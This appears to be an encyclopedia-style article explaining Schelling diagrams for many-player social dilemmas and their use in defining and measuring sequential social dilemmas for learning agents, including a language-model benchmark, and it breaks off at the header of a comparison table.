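# Schelling diagrams for social dilemmas among many agents

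## Schelling's payoff curves for choices made by many people

A Schelling diagram is a graph of the payoffs when many people face the same choice between cooperating and defecting. One curve shows what a person earns by cooperating and the other shows what the same person earns by defecting, both plotted against the number of other people who cooperate. The American economist Thomas Schelling introduced the diagram in 1973. Researchers at the AI company DeepMind used it in 2017 and 2018 to study groups of learning agents, and *OpenSocialJax* (2026), a set of test games for AI agents, uses it with a language model playing every part.

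Schelling (1973) began *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* with Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins, who had suffered a brain injury from a hockey stick, and a *Newsweek* report on why other players still would not wear helmets. Some refused out of vanity, and others thought a helmet would put them at a disadvantage. One player said it was foolish not to wear a helmet, but he didn't wear one "because the other guys don't". He added that nobody would mind if the league made everybody wear one. In a 2005 interview with Aaron Steelman, *Thomas Schelling*, Schelling said that he always looked for something interesting to put in a first paragraph, and that this was a good example of people who might all want a rule forcing them to do what none of them would do alone. The National Hockey League later required helmets for anyone who entered it after June 1, 1979, and let players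 with earlier contracts opt out by signing a waiver, according to Puck Junk's *Helmet Holdouts* (2019).

The Prisoner's Dilemma is the smallest version of the problem, with two players. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), a prosecutor offers two suspects the same deal, and each must confess or stay silent without knowing what the other will do. Staying silent is cooperating, and confessing is defecting. With illustrative payoffs, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. Defecting is then a dominant choice, meaning one that gives a player a higher payoff whatever the others do (4 beats 3, and 1 beats 0). Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own. Yet both players would get 3 instead of 1 if they both cooperated.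 The game is therefore a social dilemma, in which all do better if all cooperate than if all defect, but individuals have a reason to defect.

The dilemma comes from an externality, the effect of one player's choice on the payoffs of others. A player who switches from defecting to cooperating loses 1 and gives the other player 3. Neither player takes the other's gain into account.

A table with four cells fully describes the two-player game, but tables quickly become impractical as players join. A person facing n others, each with two options, faces 2^n possible combinations of their choices, which is more than a million for twenty others. Schelling kept only the number of people choosing each option, which reduces the million combinations to 21. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, adopted his diagram for much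 the same reason, since a payoff table for more than two players is unwieldy. The simplification assumes that everyone has the same payoffs and the same influence on everyone else, which Schelling relaxed only for some orderly cases near the end of his paper.

### A worked example

When x of the other players cooperate, a player earns C(x) by cooperating and D(x) by defecting.

Five people each hold 10 units of money. Each can keep the 10, which is defecting, or put it into a common pot, which is cooperating. An organiser triples the pot and divides it equally among all five. Each contribution therefore becomes 30 and pays 6 to each person, including the contributor. If x other people contribute, someone who contributes receives C(x) = 6(x + 1), and someone who keeps the money ends up with D(x) = 10 + 6x.

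| Other players who contribute (x) | C(x) | D(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 10 |
| 1 | 12 | 16 |
| 2 | 18 | 22 |
| 3 | 24 | 28 |
| 4 | 30 | 34 |

The diagram shows x on the horizontal axis, from 0 to 4, and money on the vertical axis. D is a straight line that rises from 10 to 34. C is a parallel line 4 units below it, rising from 6 to 30.

Since D lies above C at every x, keeping the money is the dominant strategy. The only Nash equilibrium is the left end of the D line, where nobody contributes and each player has 10. At the right end of the C line, everybody contributes and each player has 30. No single player can move the group from the first outcome to the second, because a lone contributor drops from 10 to 6.

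Two people could gain by contributing together, though. Each would see one other contributor and get C(1) = 12, more than the 10 they would have had if everyone had kept their money. The minimum viable coalition, which Schelling labelled k, is the smallest number of cooperators who are each better off than if everyone had defected, even when all the rest defect. Here k = 2. The two contributors may well resent the other three, who now have 22 each. Schelling also asked what happens once a first coalition has committed itself. In this game, two of the three hold-outs could form a second coalition and raise their payoffs from 22 to 24, which is what each of four contributors gets. The fifth player would then have 34 and would fall to 30 by joining, so no further coalition forms.

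The collective maximum is the number of cooperators at which the players' total payoff is highest. The total is 50 when nobody contributes, and each contributor adds 20, up to 150 when all five contribute. Peña and Nöldeke (2023), in *Cooperative dilemmas with binary actions and multiple players*, split the change in total payoff when one player switches into a private gain and an external gain. Here, a player who switches to contributing has a private gain of −4, and the other four receive 6 each, an external gain of 24, which together make the increase of 20. The dilemma arises because the two gains have opposite signs. Only the private gain appears as a vertical distance between the curves.

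The horizontal axis can count all the cooperators or only those among the other players. Dawes (1974), in *Formal Models of Dilemmas in Social Decision-making*, counted all of them, including the player whose payoff is in question, and warned that it is then wrong to compare the two curves at the same point. On that axis, a contributor among m contributors gets 6m and a person who keeps the money gets 10 + 6m. The lines are 10 apart, although a player who switches from keeping to contributing gives up only 4. If the organiser multiplies the pot by six instead of three, comparing the lines at the same point makes keeping the money look better when contributing is the dominant choice. Each contribution of 10 now pays 12 to everyone, including its giver, but the line for keeping the money is still 10 units higher. Counting only the other cooperators avoids this error, because the two values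 at a given x are then the payoffs from one player's two options. Carling (1987), in *The Schelling Diagram*, argued that Schelling's presentation was ambiguous between two kinds of diagram that look alike but are conceptually distinct.

### The many-person Prisoner's Dilemma

With two players, "the other" and "all the others" are the same person. With more there are cases in between, and the two-player definition no longer settles what should count as a Prisoner's Dilemma. Schelling proposed four conditions:

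1. A number of people face the same either-or choice with the same payoffs.
2. Each has a dominant choice, and it is the same one for everybody.
3. Whichever way a person chooses, that person does better the more of the others cooperate (that is, make the choice that is not dominant).
4. There is some number k, greater than 1, such that cooperators numbering k or more do better than under universal defection, and fewer than k do not.

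On the diagram, D stays above C, both curves rise to the right, and C starts lower than the left end of D but ends higher than that point. The contribution game meets all four conditions. So do games that look quite different from it, and Schelling identified four quantities in which they differ.

The first is k itself. The second is how k changes with the size of the population, which depends on the situation. If whalers want a lighthouse, they need only enough subscribers to spread the cost thin, and it makes no difference how many free riders also use the light. If they want to save the whales, k is less important than the number left outside the agreement, because once enough vessels hunt without limit, the rest cannot benefit from restraint. k can even grow faster than the population. Suppose that more than 40 vessels clog a harbour, and that members of a scheme agree to sail a third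 of the time. With 100 owners, the scheme works if 90 join, because the members put out 30 vessels at a time and the ten outsiders bring the total to 40. With 120 owners, all of them have to join to keep the total at 40.

In the contribution game, k is always just over a third of the group if the multiplier stays at three, so a group of 30 needs 11 contributors. The temptation to defect also grows with group size. A contributor in a group of 30 gets back only 1 of the 10 they put in, so the gap between the curves widens from 4 to 9. Dawes proved that the incentive to defect rises with the number of players for a class of such games.

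Schelling's third quantity is whether the gap between the curves widens or narrows from left to right, for a population of fixed size. The gap is the size of the bribe or penalty needed to keep a member in a coalition, so whether it widens or narrows matters to anyone trying to hold one together. Whaling limits get harder to sustain as more vessels observe them, because an unrestrained vessel then catches more. Sharing the cost of the lighthouse gets easier with each new subscriber, since the bill falls for the rest.

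Finally, the collective maximum need not lie at universal cooperation. Take five players with C(x) = 3(x + 1) and D(x) = 5 + 6x, so that defectors benefit twice as much as cooperators from each additional cooperator. All four conditions hold. Five cooperators earn 15 each, for a total of 75, but four cooperators earn 12 each and the lone defector earns 29, for a total of 77. Schelling's real-world example was smallpox vaccination, where the public benefit tapers off before everyone is vaccinated but the small risk from the vaccine does not. Somebody then has to decide who may opt out. The problem is worse if the collective maximum has fewer than k cooperators, because those cooperators are then worse off than if nobody had cooperated, unless the others compensate them or people take turns.

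### Curves that cross, and curves that slope apart

Schelling did not think his four conditions described a very special case. He saw the general problem as people choosing separately and settling on a result that they could all improve on, or whose total payoff they could raise, by organising. (CORE Econ's economics textbook defines "social dilemma" about this broadly.) He slid and tilted the two lines and found many pairs of curves that have this problem but do not fit the many-person Prisoner's Dilemma.

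If the left end of C is raised above D, cooperating is the better choice when few others cooperate, and defecting is better when many do. Schelling's example was carrying a tow cable in the car, which is worth the trouble if hardly anyone else has one but a waste if everyone does. The population settles where the curves cross, with some people cooperating and others defecting. This mixed equilibrium is stable because cooperating becomes the better choice if the number of cooperators falls below that point and the worse choice if it rises above it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this shape as a many-player version of Chicken, the game in which each driver wants to go straight if the other swerves. When both curves rise to the right, the equilibrium is inefficient because everyone would gain from more cooperation. A few people can improve the outcome by starting to cooperate,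 but some existing cooperators may stop in response.

The lines can also cross the other way, with D higher on the left and C higher on the right. Each person then wants to do what most others are doing, and there are two stable equilibria, everybody defecting and everybody cooperating. This is the many-player Stag Hunt, named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together. No one has to enforce the better equilibrium once people reach it, but it is difficult to get enough of them to switch to cooperating at the same time.

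The hockey players arguably belong here rather than in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A player who says he goes without a helmet because the others do is not describing a dominant choice. Puck Junk also reports that only about 30 percent of NHL players went without helmets in the 1978–79 season, before the rule came in, which would be odd if playing without one were each player's better choice whatever the others did. Attitudes and equipment may have changed since 1969, so this is weak evidence about the curves in that year.

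Schelling argued that a many-person Prisoner's Dilemma can be a game with two equilibria that has too few players. One example has the payoff curves C(x) = 5 + 4x and D(x) = 10 + 2x.

| Other players who cooperate (x) | C(x) | D(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 1 | 9 | 12 |
| 2 | 13 | 14 |
| 3 | 17 | 16 |
| 4 | 21 | 18 |

Changing the number of players can change the game even when the payoff formulas stay the same. With three players, x can only be 0, 1 or 2. Defecting gives a higher payoff in each of those rows, so it is dominant, but three cooperators would get 13 each while three defectors get 10, which makes the game a Prisoner's Dilemma with k = 3. With five players, the last two rows also apply. If all five cooperate, each gets 21 and would drop to 18 by defecting, so universal cooperation is stable, as is universal defection at 10 each. If only three of the five cooperate, a cooperator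 would gain by defecting (14 against 13) and a defector would gain by cooperating (17 against 16). With two players there is no dilemma, because mutual cooperation gives each player 9 and mutual defection gives each 10.

Schelling stated that the argument works only if payoffs depend on the number of cooperators rather than their proportion, and if the curves would meet when extended. Parallel lines fail the second condition. For instance, if each contribution in the earlier example paid everyone 6 units regardless of group size, keeping the money would stay 4 units better no matter how many people joined.

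The curves can also slope in opposite directions, as in Schelling's drawing of "the commons", which he meant to represent a choice between two pastures or two roads. A driver who leaves the main road for a detour helps everyone still on the main road and slows everyone on the detour. Suppose each of five drivers gets D(x) = 10 + 3x on the main road and C(x) = 9 − x on the detour, where x is the number of other drivers on the detour. The main road is always the better choice for each driver, and if all five take it, their payoffs total 50. If two take the detour, the total is 64, the highest possible, but those two get 8 each while the other three get 16 each. No group of drivers can gain by taking the detour together unless the others compensate them. If all five took the detour, they would get only 5 each, so this is not a social dilemma in the strict sense, even though the equilibrium total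 is well below the maximum. For grazing land that people either use or leave alone, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws a nearly flat C curve under a D curve that climbs steeply and then levels off, which is closer to what most writers now mean by a commons.

Information can do harm where payoff curves of opposite slope cross. Schelling imagined drivers who are unfamiliar with two emergency routes and split between them at random. This split may be better for the group than the equilibrium. If it is, a traffic helicopter that reports which road is emptier makes things worse, because drivers switch to that road until both are equally slow.

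If both curves are straight and no two of their four end points are at the same height, there are twelve distinct cases. The end points can be ranked from highest to lowest in 24 ways, but each case is counted twice because the names of the two choices can be swapped. Schelling sketched all twelve, though he thought several of the differences between them unimportant. Bent curves allow more cases, including ones where the curves cross twice. For example, a committee meeting is not worth attending if there will be no quorum, becomes worth attending around the point where one more member matters, and stops being worth attending once the room is full. Schelling also looked briefly at three-way choices. He called all his equilibria "potential" ones because the curves leave out the order and timing of people's decisions.

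### Why "cooperate" is not a single move for a learning agent

Schelling's players pick one of two options, whereas an agent trained by reinforcement learning acts, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. It learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions from what it observes. Several such agents in one world are playing a Markov game, which runs over many steps, with the players' joint actions changing the state of the world and each player receiving its own reward. An agent's payoff is the expected sum of its rewards over time, $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right]$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. In the apple-collecting game in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017), an agent has eight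 actions at each of 1,000 steps: it can step in four directions, turn left or right, fire a beam that can knock a rival out of play for a while, or stand still. None of these actions is itself "cooperate", and even the effect of picking an apple on other agents depends on the situation. In the game in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017), apples regrow faster when more apples remain nearby, so taking one from a full patch has little effect on the others, while taking the last one leaves the patch bare for the rest of the episode. The action is the same both times, and only the agent's conduct over many steps shows whether it is holding back. Leibo and colleagues therefore applied the words "cooperate" and "defect" to policies. C(x) then becomes the payoff to an agent that follows a cooperative policy while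 x of the others do so too, which requires a criterion for deciding which policies count as cooperative.

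## Defining a social dilemma among learning agents

### Two players and a measured table

Leibo and colleagues worked with two agents at a time, so a table with four cells was enough. Each player gets R if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T (for "temptation") and the cooperator gets S (for "sucker"). The table is a social dilemma if it satisfies four inequalities:

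- R > P: mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
- R > S: mutual cooperation beats cooperating with a defector.
- 2R > T + S: mutual cooperation beats an even chance of exploiting the other player or being exploited.
- T > R, which they called greed, or P > S, which they called fear, or both.

A Markov game does not specify these four payoffs directly, so Leibo and colleagues measured them. In Gathering, their apple-collecting game, they treated frequent use of the beam as a sign of defection. They took cooperative policies from agents trained where apples were plentiful and victims of a hit lost little time, and defecting policies from agents trained where apples were scarce and victims lost a lot of time. They then drew policies from the two sets, matched them against each other for an episode, and recorded the rewards in the cell for that pairing. They repeated this until the averages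 settled, which gave them an empirical payoff matrix. By their definition, a Markov game with two such sets of policies is a sequential social dilemma if the matrix measured from at least one state satisfies the inequalities.

The sets of cooperative and defecting policies must not overlap, but they need not cover every policy. Aggressiveness is a matter of degree, so the researcher picks two thresholds, and a policy between them counts as neither cooperative nor defecting.

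Most versions of Gathering that were social dilemmas were Prisoner's Dilemmas. Greed plays a part because an agent that knocks out its rival has all the apples to itself. Fear does too, because two aggressive agents tend to take turns knocking each other out, which gives each some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one gets none. Leibo and colleagues also tested Wolfpack, in which two wolves chase a prey and earn more if both are nearby when it is caught. They found Prisoner's Dilemmas, Stag Hunts and games of Chicken, depending on the size of the bonus and how close the wolves had to be.

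The matrix leaves out how hard each policy is to learn. Agents with larger neural networks defected more in Gathering, where the difficult skill is aiming at a rival, and less in Wolfpack, where the hard part is hunting together. The same change in the agents can therefore have opposite effects in two games that both have Prisoner's Dilemma matrices.

Such a table soon becomes unwieldy with more players. Perolat and colleagues trained twelve agents together, so they could not apply the two-player method directly and used Schelling's curves instead.

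### The definition for any number of players

Hughes and colleagues then based the definition itself on the diagram. An N-player sequential social dilemma is a Markov game together with two disjoint sets of policies, one for cooperation and one for defection, that meet three conditions:

1. Players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.
2. Players prefer mutual cooperation to being exploited, that is, to cooperating while everyone else defects.
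3. There is fear, greed, or both. Fear means that players prefer mutual defection to being exploited, so defecting pays more when few others cooperate. Greed means that they prefer exploiting cooperators to mutual cooperation, so defecting pays more when most others cooperate.

The definition applies to the game and the policy sets together. If the agents labeled cooperative in an apple-collecting game stood still, mutual cooperation would earn nothing, and that combination of game and policies would fail the definition even though the game had not changed.

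This class is broader than Schelling's many-person Prisoner's Dilemma because it does not require a dominant choice or rising curves.

Hughes and colleagues described their definition as consistent with the two-player one, but it has no counterpart to 2R > T + S. It therefore admits games in which the group does best when somebody defects, such as the earlier five-player example, where four cooperators and one defector earn more in total than five cooperators. The definition in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) excludes that example because it requires the group to do better whenever an agent chooses cooperation over defection.

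### Fear, greed and the three classes

With two players, x is either 0 or 1, and each row of the payoff matrix is a curve on the diagram. Leibo and colleagues used the payoffs below for the three standard games.

| Game | Player's choice | Other player defects (x = 0) | Other player cooperates (x = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | Cooperate, C(x) | 0 | 4 |
| Stag Hunt | Defect, D(x) | 1 | 3 |
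| Chicken | Cooperate, C(x) | 1 | 3 |
| Chicken | Defect, D(x) | 0 | 4 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperate, C(x) | 0 | 3 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Defect, D(x) | 1 | 4 |

The Stag Hunt has fear without greed. The D curve starts above the C curve when the other player defects (1 against 0) and ends below it when the other player cooperates (3 against 4), so the only reason to defect is worry that the other player will.

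Chicken has greed without fear. The C curve starts above the D curve (1 against 0) when the other player defects and ends below it (3 against 4) when the other player cooperates. A player would therefore rather give way than have both defect, but would most like to defect while the other player gives way.

The Prisoner's Dilemma has both, since D is 1 above C at each end.

Researchers use the same labels for larger groups. The agents in *Statistical discrimination in learning agents* (2021) either paddle or flail, and each meets five others. Paddling gives a higher reward than flailing when paddlers are common and a lower one when they are rare, so the game is a Stag Hunt. The snow-clearing game in *Efficient Adaptation in Mixed-Motive Environments via Hierarchical Opponent Modeling and Planning* (2024) is Chicken, which many papers call the Snowdrift game, because an agent does best to clear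 snow if nobody else will and to leave it to the others if somebody does.

*OpenSocialJax* includes two games that represent different kinds of dilemma. In OpenCleanup, apples grow only if someone cleans a river. An agent earns more by free-riding on four cleaners than by joining them, but a lone cleaner earns more than an agent in a group where nobody cleans, so the game has greed without fear. In OpenHarvest, where apples grow back only near other apples, defecting yields a higher reward than cooperating at every x, so the game has both greed and fear.

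Fear and greed describe only the two ends of the diagram, and in a larger group the order of the curves can reverse in the middle. Suppose a project is worth 10 to each of five people if at least three contribute, and each contributor gives up 3. As x goes from 0 to 4, C(x) is −3, −3, 7, 7, 7 and D(x) is 0, 0, 0, 10, 10. Mutual cooperation gives each person 7 and mutual defection gives each person 0. There is fear on the left and greed on the right, but neither choice is dominant, because when exactly two others contribute, a person gets 7 by contributing and 0 by holding back. Exactly three people contributing is a Nash equilibrium. Fear and greed together therefore do not always make a Prisoner's Dilemma in Schelling's sense, which depends on the whole diagram.

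### Dilemmas in which defecting pays first

Hughes and colleagues were mainly interested in dilemmas where the reward for defecting comes early and the damage comes late. They called a sequential social dilemma intertemporal if defecting is the best choice in the short term. More exactly, given one agent, any policies for the others, and a starting state, the policy that earns the agent the most reward over the next k steps must be a defecting one for every sufficiently small k.

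Both of their main games are meant to fit this definition. In Harvest, on which OpenHarvest is based, an agent receives a reward of 1 as soon as it picks an apple, while the loss of regrowth is spread over the rest of the episode. In Cleanup, on which OpenCleanup is based, an agent can't pick apples while it is at the river. The definition has to be read loosely at the start of a Cleanup episode, because the river is too dirty for any apples to grow and every policy earns nothing for a while.

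Over a short enough period, the other agents' choices have little effect, so Hughes and colleagues drew the short-term diagram as two flat lines, with D above C. That diagram shows no dilemma, because agents receive less when everyone cooperates than when everyone defects. The gains from cooperation appear only when the payoffs cover a longer period. This makes such games hard for a learning agent, which has to connect a reward it gives up now with apples that grow much later.

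### Two ways of counting cooperators

The definition is clear in words, but the formulas that Hughes and colleagues attached to it have an indexing problem. They considered a group with ℓ cooperators in total and wrote R_c(ℓ) for the cooperators' average payoff and R_d(ℓ) for the defectors'. A player who sees x others cooperating can join them, which brings the total to x + 1, or defect, which leaves it at x. In their notation, then,

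$$C(x) = R_c(x+1), \qquad D(x) = R_d(x).$$

Their diagrams plot these two curves. But they stated fear as R_d(i) > R_c(i) for sufficiently small i, and greed as the same inequality for sufficiently large i. With i as the total count, this compares the curves at the same point, which Dawes warned against.

In the contribution game with the pot multiplied by six, C(x) = 12(x + 1) and D(x) = 10 + 12x.

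| i | R_c(i) | R_d(i) | C(i) | D(i) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 10 | 12 | 10 |
| 1 | 12 | 22 | 24 | 22 |
| 2 | 24 | 34 | 36 | 34 |
| 3 | 36 | 46 | 48 | 46 |
| 4 | 48 | 58 | 60 | 58 |
| 5 | 60 | none | none | none |

Contributing always pays 2 more than keeping the money, and the game has no conflict of interest. But anyone who applies the formula literally will find both fear and greed, and will classify the game as a Prisoner's Dilemma.

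If both curves rise, the literal formula can give false positives for fear or greed but not false negatives, because it compares D(i) with C(i − 1), which is lower than C(i). The error equals the step from C(i − 1) to C(i), which is often tiny when there are many agents but can be large in a group of five.

The condition about being exploited, which Hughes and colleagues wrote as R_c(N) > R_c(0), has a related problem because neither way of counting cooperators defines both terms. Under the total count, R_c(0) is the average payoff of the cooperators in a group that has none. If the index counts only the other players, R_c(0) is the payoff to a lone cooperator, but R_c(N) is undefined because a player has only N − 1 others.

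Their own two-player examples index payoffs by the number of other cooperators. They give greed in Chicken as R_d(1) > R_c(1) and fear in Stag Hunt as R_d(0) > R_c(0), which are correct under this count. If the index is the total number of cooperators, both payoffs exist only at index 1, where the formula compares T with S. T is larger in all three games in the table above, so the comparison does not distinguish them.

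The intended meaning is not in doubt, and it is easy to write down with C(x) and D(x), where x runs from 0 to N − 1. A Markov game with disjoint sets of cooperative and defecting policies is a sequential social dilemma if:

1. C(N − 1) > D(0), so mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
2. C(N − 1) > C(0), so mutual cooperation beats being exploited.
3. D(x) > C(x) for small x, starting from x = 0 (fear), or for large x, up to x = N − 1 (greed), or both.

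The contribution game is a social dilemma when the pot is tripled. Each player earns 30 if everyone contributes, which is more than the 10 each earns if nobody does or the 6 a lone contributor earns. Defecting also earns 4 more than contributing, both when none of the others contribute and when all of them do, so the game has both fear and greed. When the pot is multiplied by six, the game still meets the first two conditions but has neither fear nor greed, so it is not a social dilemma.

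### How later papers count

Later papers have kept repeating the original formulas. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, reprinted them unchanged but explained the diagram in terms of how many of the other players cooperate. *SocialJax* (2025), an earlier set of test games, also repeats them, including R_c(0), and then plots the correct curves. *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024) copies the definition too, but its test for greed is R_d(3) > R_c(3), which fits a count of the other cooperators in a group of four. *OpenSocialJax* gives the literal formulas in its main text, while its appendix converts them to C(x) and D(x) and compares the two at the same x. These authors generally read their diagrams correctly, so the printed definition is mostly a danger to someone who turns it into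 code.

Other papers avoid the problem. *Predicting human cooperation* (2024) defines ℓ as the number of cooperators among the remaining N − 1 players before introducing fear and greed. The physics paper *Directed percolation in higher-order social dilemmas* (2026) indexes its payoffs the same way. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* needs no count because it replaces one player's policy and holds everyone else's fixed.

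Schelling diagrams can also plot payoffs against the total number of cooperators, provided that the comparison accounts for the player's own choice. Pretorius, Makkink and colleagues (2020) used this convention in *A game-theoretic analysis of networked system control for common-pool resource management*, which studied four agents controlling valves on a shared water supply. In the reviews of the paper published by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2020), one reviewer explained why most researchers in the field count only the other cooperators. The reviewer wrote that both conventions are correct in principle, but that a total-count diagram has to be read diagonally, comparing R_c at one point with R_d at the point to its left. Counting only the others puts the two payoffs on the same vertical line, which makes a dominant choice or a Nash equilibrium easy to see. It would also have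 simplified the paper's condition for fear and greed by removing the shift of one from its indices. Another reviewer thought that Pretorius and colleagues had marked the wrong equilibrium on one of their diagrams. The reviewer gave no reason, but that mistake is easy to make when reading diagonally.

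## Estimating the curves from trained agents

Games such as Cleanup and Harvest have rules but no payoff formulas, so researchers have to estimate C(x) and D(x) by running the game. The procedure has five steps:

1. Decide what counts as cooperating and what counts as defecting.
2. Obtain policies of each kind.
3. Run the game with every possible number of cooperators, from none to all.
4. For each number, average the returns of the cooperators and of the defectors separately. An agent's return is the total reward it collects in an episode.
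5. Plot each average above the number of other cooperators those agents faced.

A Schelling diagram treats players as interchangeable, so a five-player game requires only six group compositions, one for each number of cooperators from zero to five, instead of 32. If some players start in better positions than others, researchers can rotate which players cooperate, as in *OpenSocialJax*.

Most group compositions give two points. For example, a group of two cooperators and three defectors gives C(1) and D(2). A group of five defectors gives only D(0), and a group of five cooperators gives only C(4). The values of C and D at the same x therefore come from different groups, so chance differences between those groups' episodes affect the estimated gap between the curves.

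The estimates are noisiest at the points used to test for fear and greed. The test for fear uses C(0), which is estimated from one cooperator per episode, and the test for greed uses D(4), which is estimated from one defector per episode. *SocialJax* uses 30 evaluation episodes. *OpenSocialJax* uses three episodes per composition, each with five trials on the same map. Shading the interquartile range around each curve can show this uncertainty, as *Statistical discrimination in learning agents* does for its paddlers and flailers.

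### Taggers and non-taggers

Perolat and colleagues gave only some of their agents a beam that removes whoever it hits from the game for 25 steps. A hit carries no reward or penalty itself, and affects rewards only because the removed agent cannot eat apples while it is gone. At each step, an apple regrows in an empty spot with probability 0.1 if more than four apples remain within two squares, 0.05 if three or four remain, 0.01 if one or two remain, and 0 if none do.

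After 3,000 training episodes, taggers had higher returns than non-taggers at every point on the diagram. Tagging was therefore the dominant choice, and every agent tagged at equilibrium. This equilibrium was inefficient, because the average return over all agents was highest with seven non-taggers. Beyond five non-taggers, each additional one raised the taggers' returns and lowered those of the other non-taggers. The curves had opposite slopes there, as in Schelling's example of the two roads.

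A separate experiment with one tagger and eleven non-taggers suggests why tagging was advantageous. The tagger drove the others out of a small territory and harvested it sustainably, while the non-taggers generally exhausted the apples on the rest of the map.

After 500 episodes, by contrast, both curves fell from left to right, so every agent did worse when another agent switched from tagging to not tagging. If not tagging counts as cooperating, the game at that stage fails the definition of a sequential social dilemma, because C(N − 1) is lower than C(0). Only the agents' learned behaviour changed between 500 and 3,000 episodes, not the rules.

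It is also doubtful that not tagging counts as cooperation. When every agent could tag, the group went through three phases. At first the agents wandered and apples stayed plentiful. From about 900 episodes, they harvested so fast that the apples ran out. After about 1,500 episodes, the orchard began to recover because the agents increasingly tagged one another out of the game, leaving fewer to harvest at any time. Groups that could not tag often exhausted their apples before the end of an episode.

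Perolat and colleagues kept Schelling's neutral labels, L and R, for the two choices. They also drew diagrams comparing fast and slow agents, agents that put more or less weight on later rewards, and agents with large and small neural networks. A Schelling diagram can compare any two kinds of agent, but calling one kind cooperative requires a separate argument.

### Cleanup and Harvest

Hughes and colleagues wanted diagrams in which the two choices were recognisably cooperation and defection. Both of their games have five agents, and each apple gives a reward of 1. In Cleanup, new waste appears in the river with probability 0.5 at each step until it covers 40 percent of the river. Apples grow more slowly as waste builds up and stop growing near that limit, where every episode starts. In Harvest, the chance that an apple regrows at each step is 0.05 with at least three apples within two squares,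 0.02 with two, 0.005 with one and 0 with none. Agents in both games can also fine each other, which takes 1 from the fining agent's reward and 50 from its target's.

The games were too complex for the researchers to derive cooperative and defecting policies analytically, so they altered the environment and let agents learn in it. In Harvest, they created cooperators by preventing some agents from picking apples where few remained. In Cleanup, they created defectors by removing some agents' ability to clean, and encouraged the others to cooperate with a small reward for the group's success. Anyone using this method has to exclude this kind of reward from the plotted payoffs, because it would raise the C curve for reasons unrelated to the game.

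Another method changes only the rewards. *SocialJax* takes cooperators from groups trained on a shared reward and defectors from groups in which each agent received its own reward. The diagram for Cleanup shows greed, and apples grow only if at least three agents cooperate. The diagrams for Harvest show fear, but an agent does better by cooperating when everyone else cooperates.

The Harvest maps also differ in how much damage one defector can do. In the open orchard, a single defector severely reduces the others' returns because it takes the last apple in each patch. On a map that divides the apples between two rooms, severe damage requires more than one defector, because a lone defector that has emptied one room must find the entrance to the other.

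### Language models with assigned motives

In *OpenSocialJax*, all five agents are copies of OpenAI's language model GPT-6-Luna, and the prompts for cooperators and defectors differ in one item. Cooperators are told that they care about the whole group and are willing to give up some of their own apples, while defectors are told that they care only about their own score. No agent knows the others' roles.

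The games are harder than the originals because agents must discover some of the rules. In OpenCleanup, waste comes in five colours and three shades, and an agent makes a cleaning tool by picking up two parts. Only seven of the 16 possible ordered pairs work. In OpenHarvest, an apple's colour and ripeness determine its value and how fast it regrows. The map and the hidden rules stay the same for five trials of up to 400 steps, and agents can carry notes from one trial to the next.

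These prompts assign a motive, whereas Hughes and colleagues imposed a behaviour, so a selfish agent in OpenCleanup may still clean if it expects to gain. D(0) is therefore the payoff in a group of five selfish agents, some of whom may clean. A lone group-minded agent still earned more than D(0), so the OpenCleanup diagram has greed but no fear, while the OpenHarvest diagram has both.

The method also depends on how well the model plays. A group-minded agent will earn little from restraint if it does not know how to keep an orchard alive. When the researchers ran teams of five identical models without assigned roles, GPT-6-Luna's teams stripped the OpenHarvest orchard early in every trial and averaged 8.9 points per agent. Teams of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 13.5, the highest of the eight models tested, partly because they waited for apples to regrow. A diagram drawn with Claude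 might therefore have different curves.

### From the diagram to mixed teams

The same researchers put five different models into one team, without assigned roles. In OpenCleanup, Claude kept cleaning and its share of the work grew over the trials, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B almost stopped. The models that cleaned the least gained the most, but the mixed team still collected more apples than any single-model team except Claude's. In OpenHarvest, Claude stopped leaving apples to regrow, and one of its notes reads "Leaving apples there to regrow is futile. Eat fast." Its return fell to the level of the others, and the orchard ran out about as quickly as it did for the single-model teams other than Claude's.

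Both outcomes broadly fit the diagrams. OpenCleanup has greed but no fear, so one would expect some agents to clean while others benefit from their work. Teams of identical models also moved in this direction. For nearly every model, cleaning became concentrated in fewer agents as the trials went on. In one GPT-6-Luna team, an agent ate 39 apples in a trial without going to the river, while another cleared 49 cells of waste and ate none. In OpenHarvest, defecting had a higher payoff at every x, so one would expect restraint to disappear, and Claude did stop showing it.

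The diagrams do not explain why Claude was the model that cleaned, or how long restraint would last. They were made using only GPT-6-Luna, which did not play in the mixed team. In all-Claude teams, the orchard survived longest in the second trial and for shorter periods in later trials, as the agents concluded that the others would take whatever they left.

It is also unclear how much Claude sacrificed by cleaning. The researchers compared its return in the mixed team with its return in an all-Claude team, which compares two points on the C curve. The sacrifice is the gap between C and D at the same x, and measuring it would require a run in which Claude stopped cleaning while the others carried on as before. If the others would have cleaned very little, Claude may have been doing what was best for itself. It did have some help, though, as it wrote in one of its notes that three other agents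 were treating waste and only one never cleaned.

### Do the published diagrams agree?

Four published diagrams of Cleanup all show greed, and none appears to show fear. They differ in what happens to the first agent to start cleaning.

| Diagram | Defectors | Lone cleaner's payoff compared with that when nobody cooperates |
|---|---|---|
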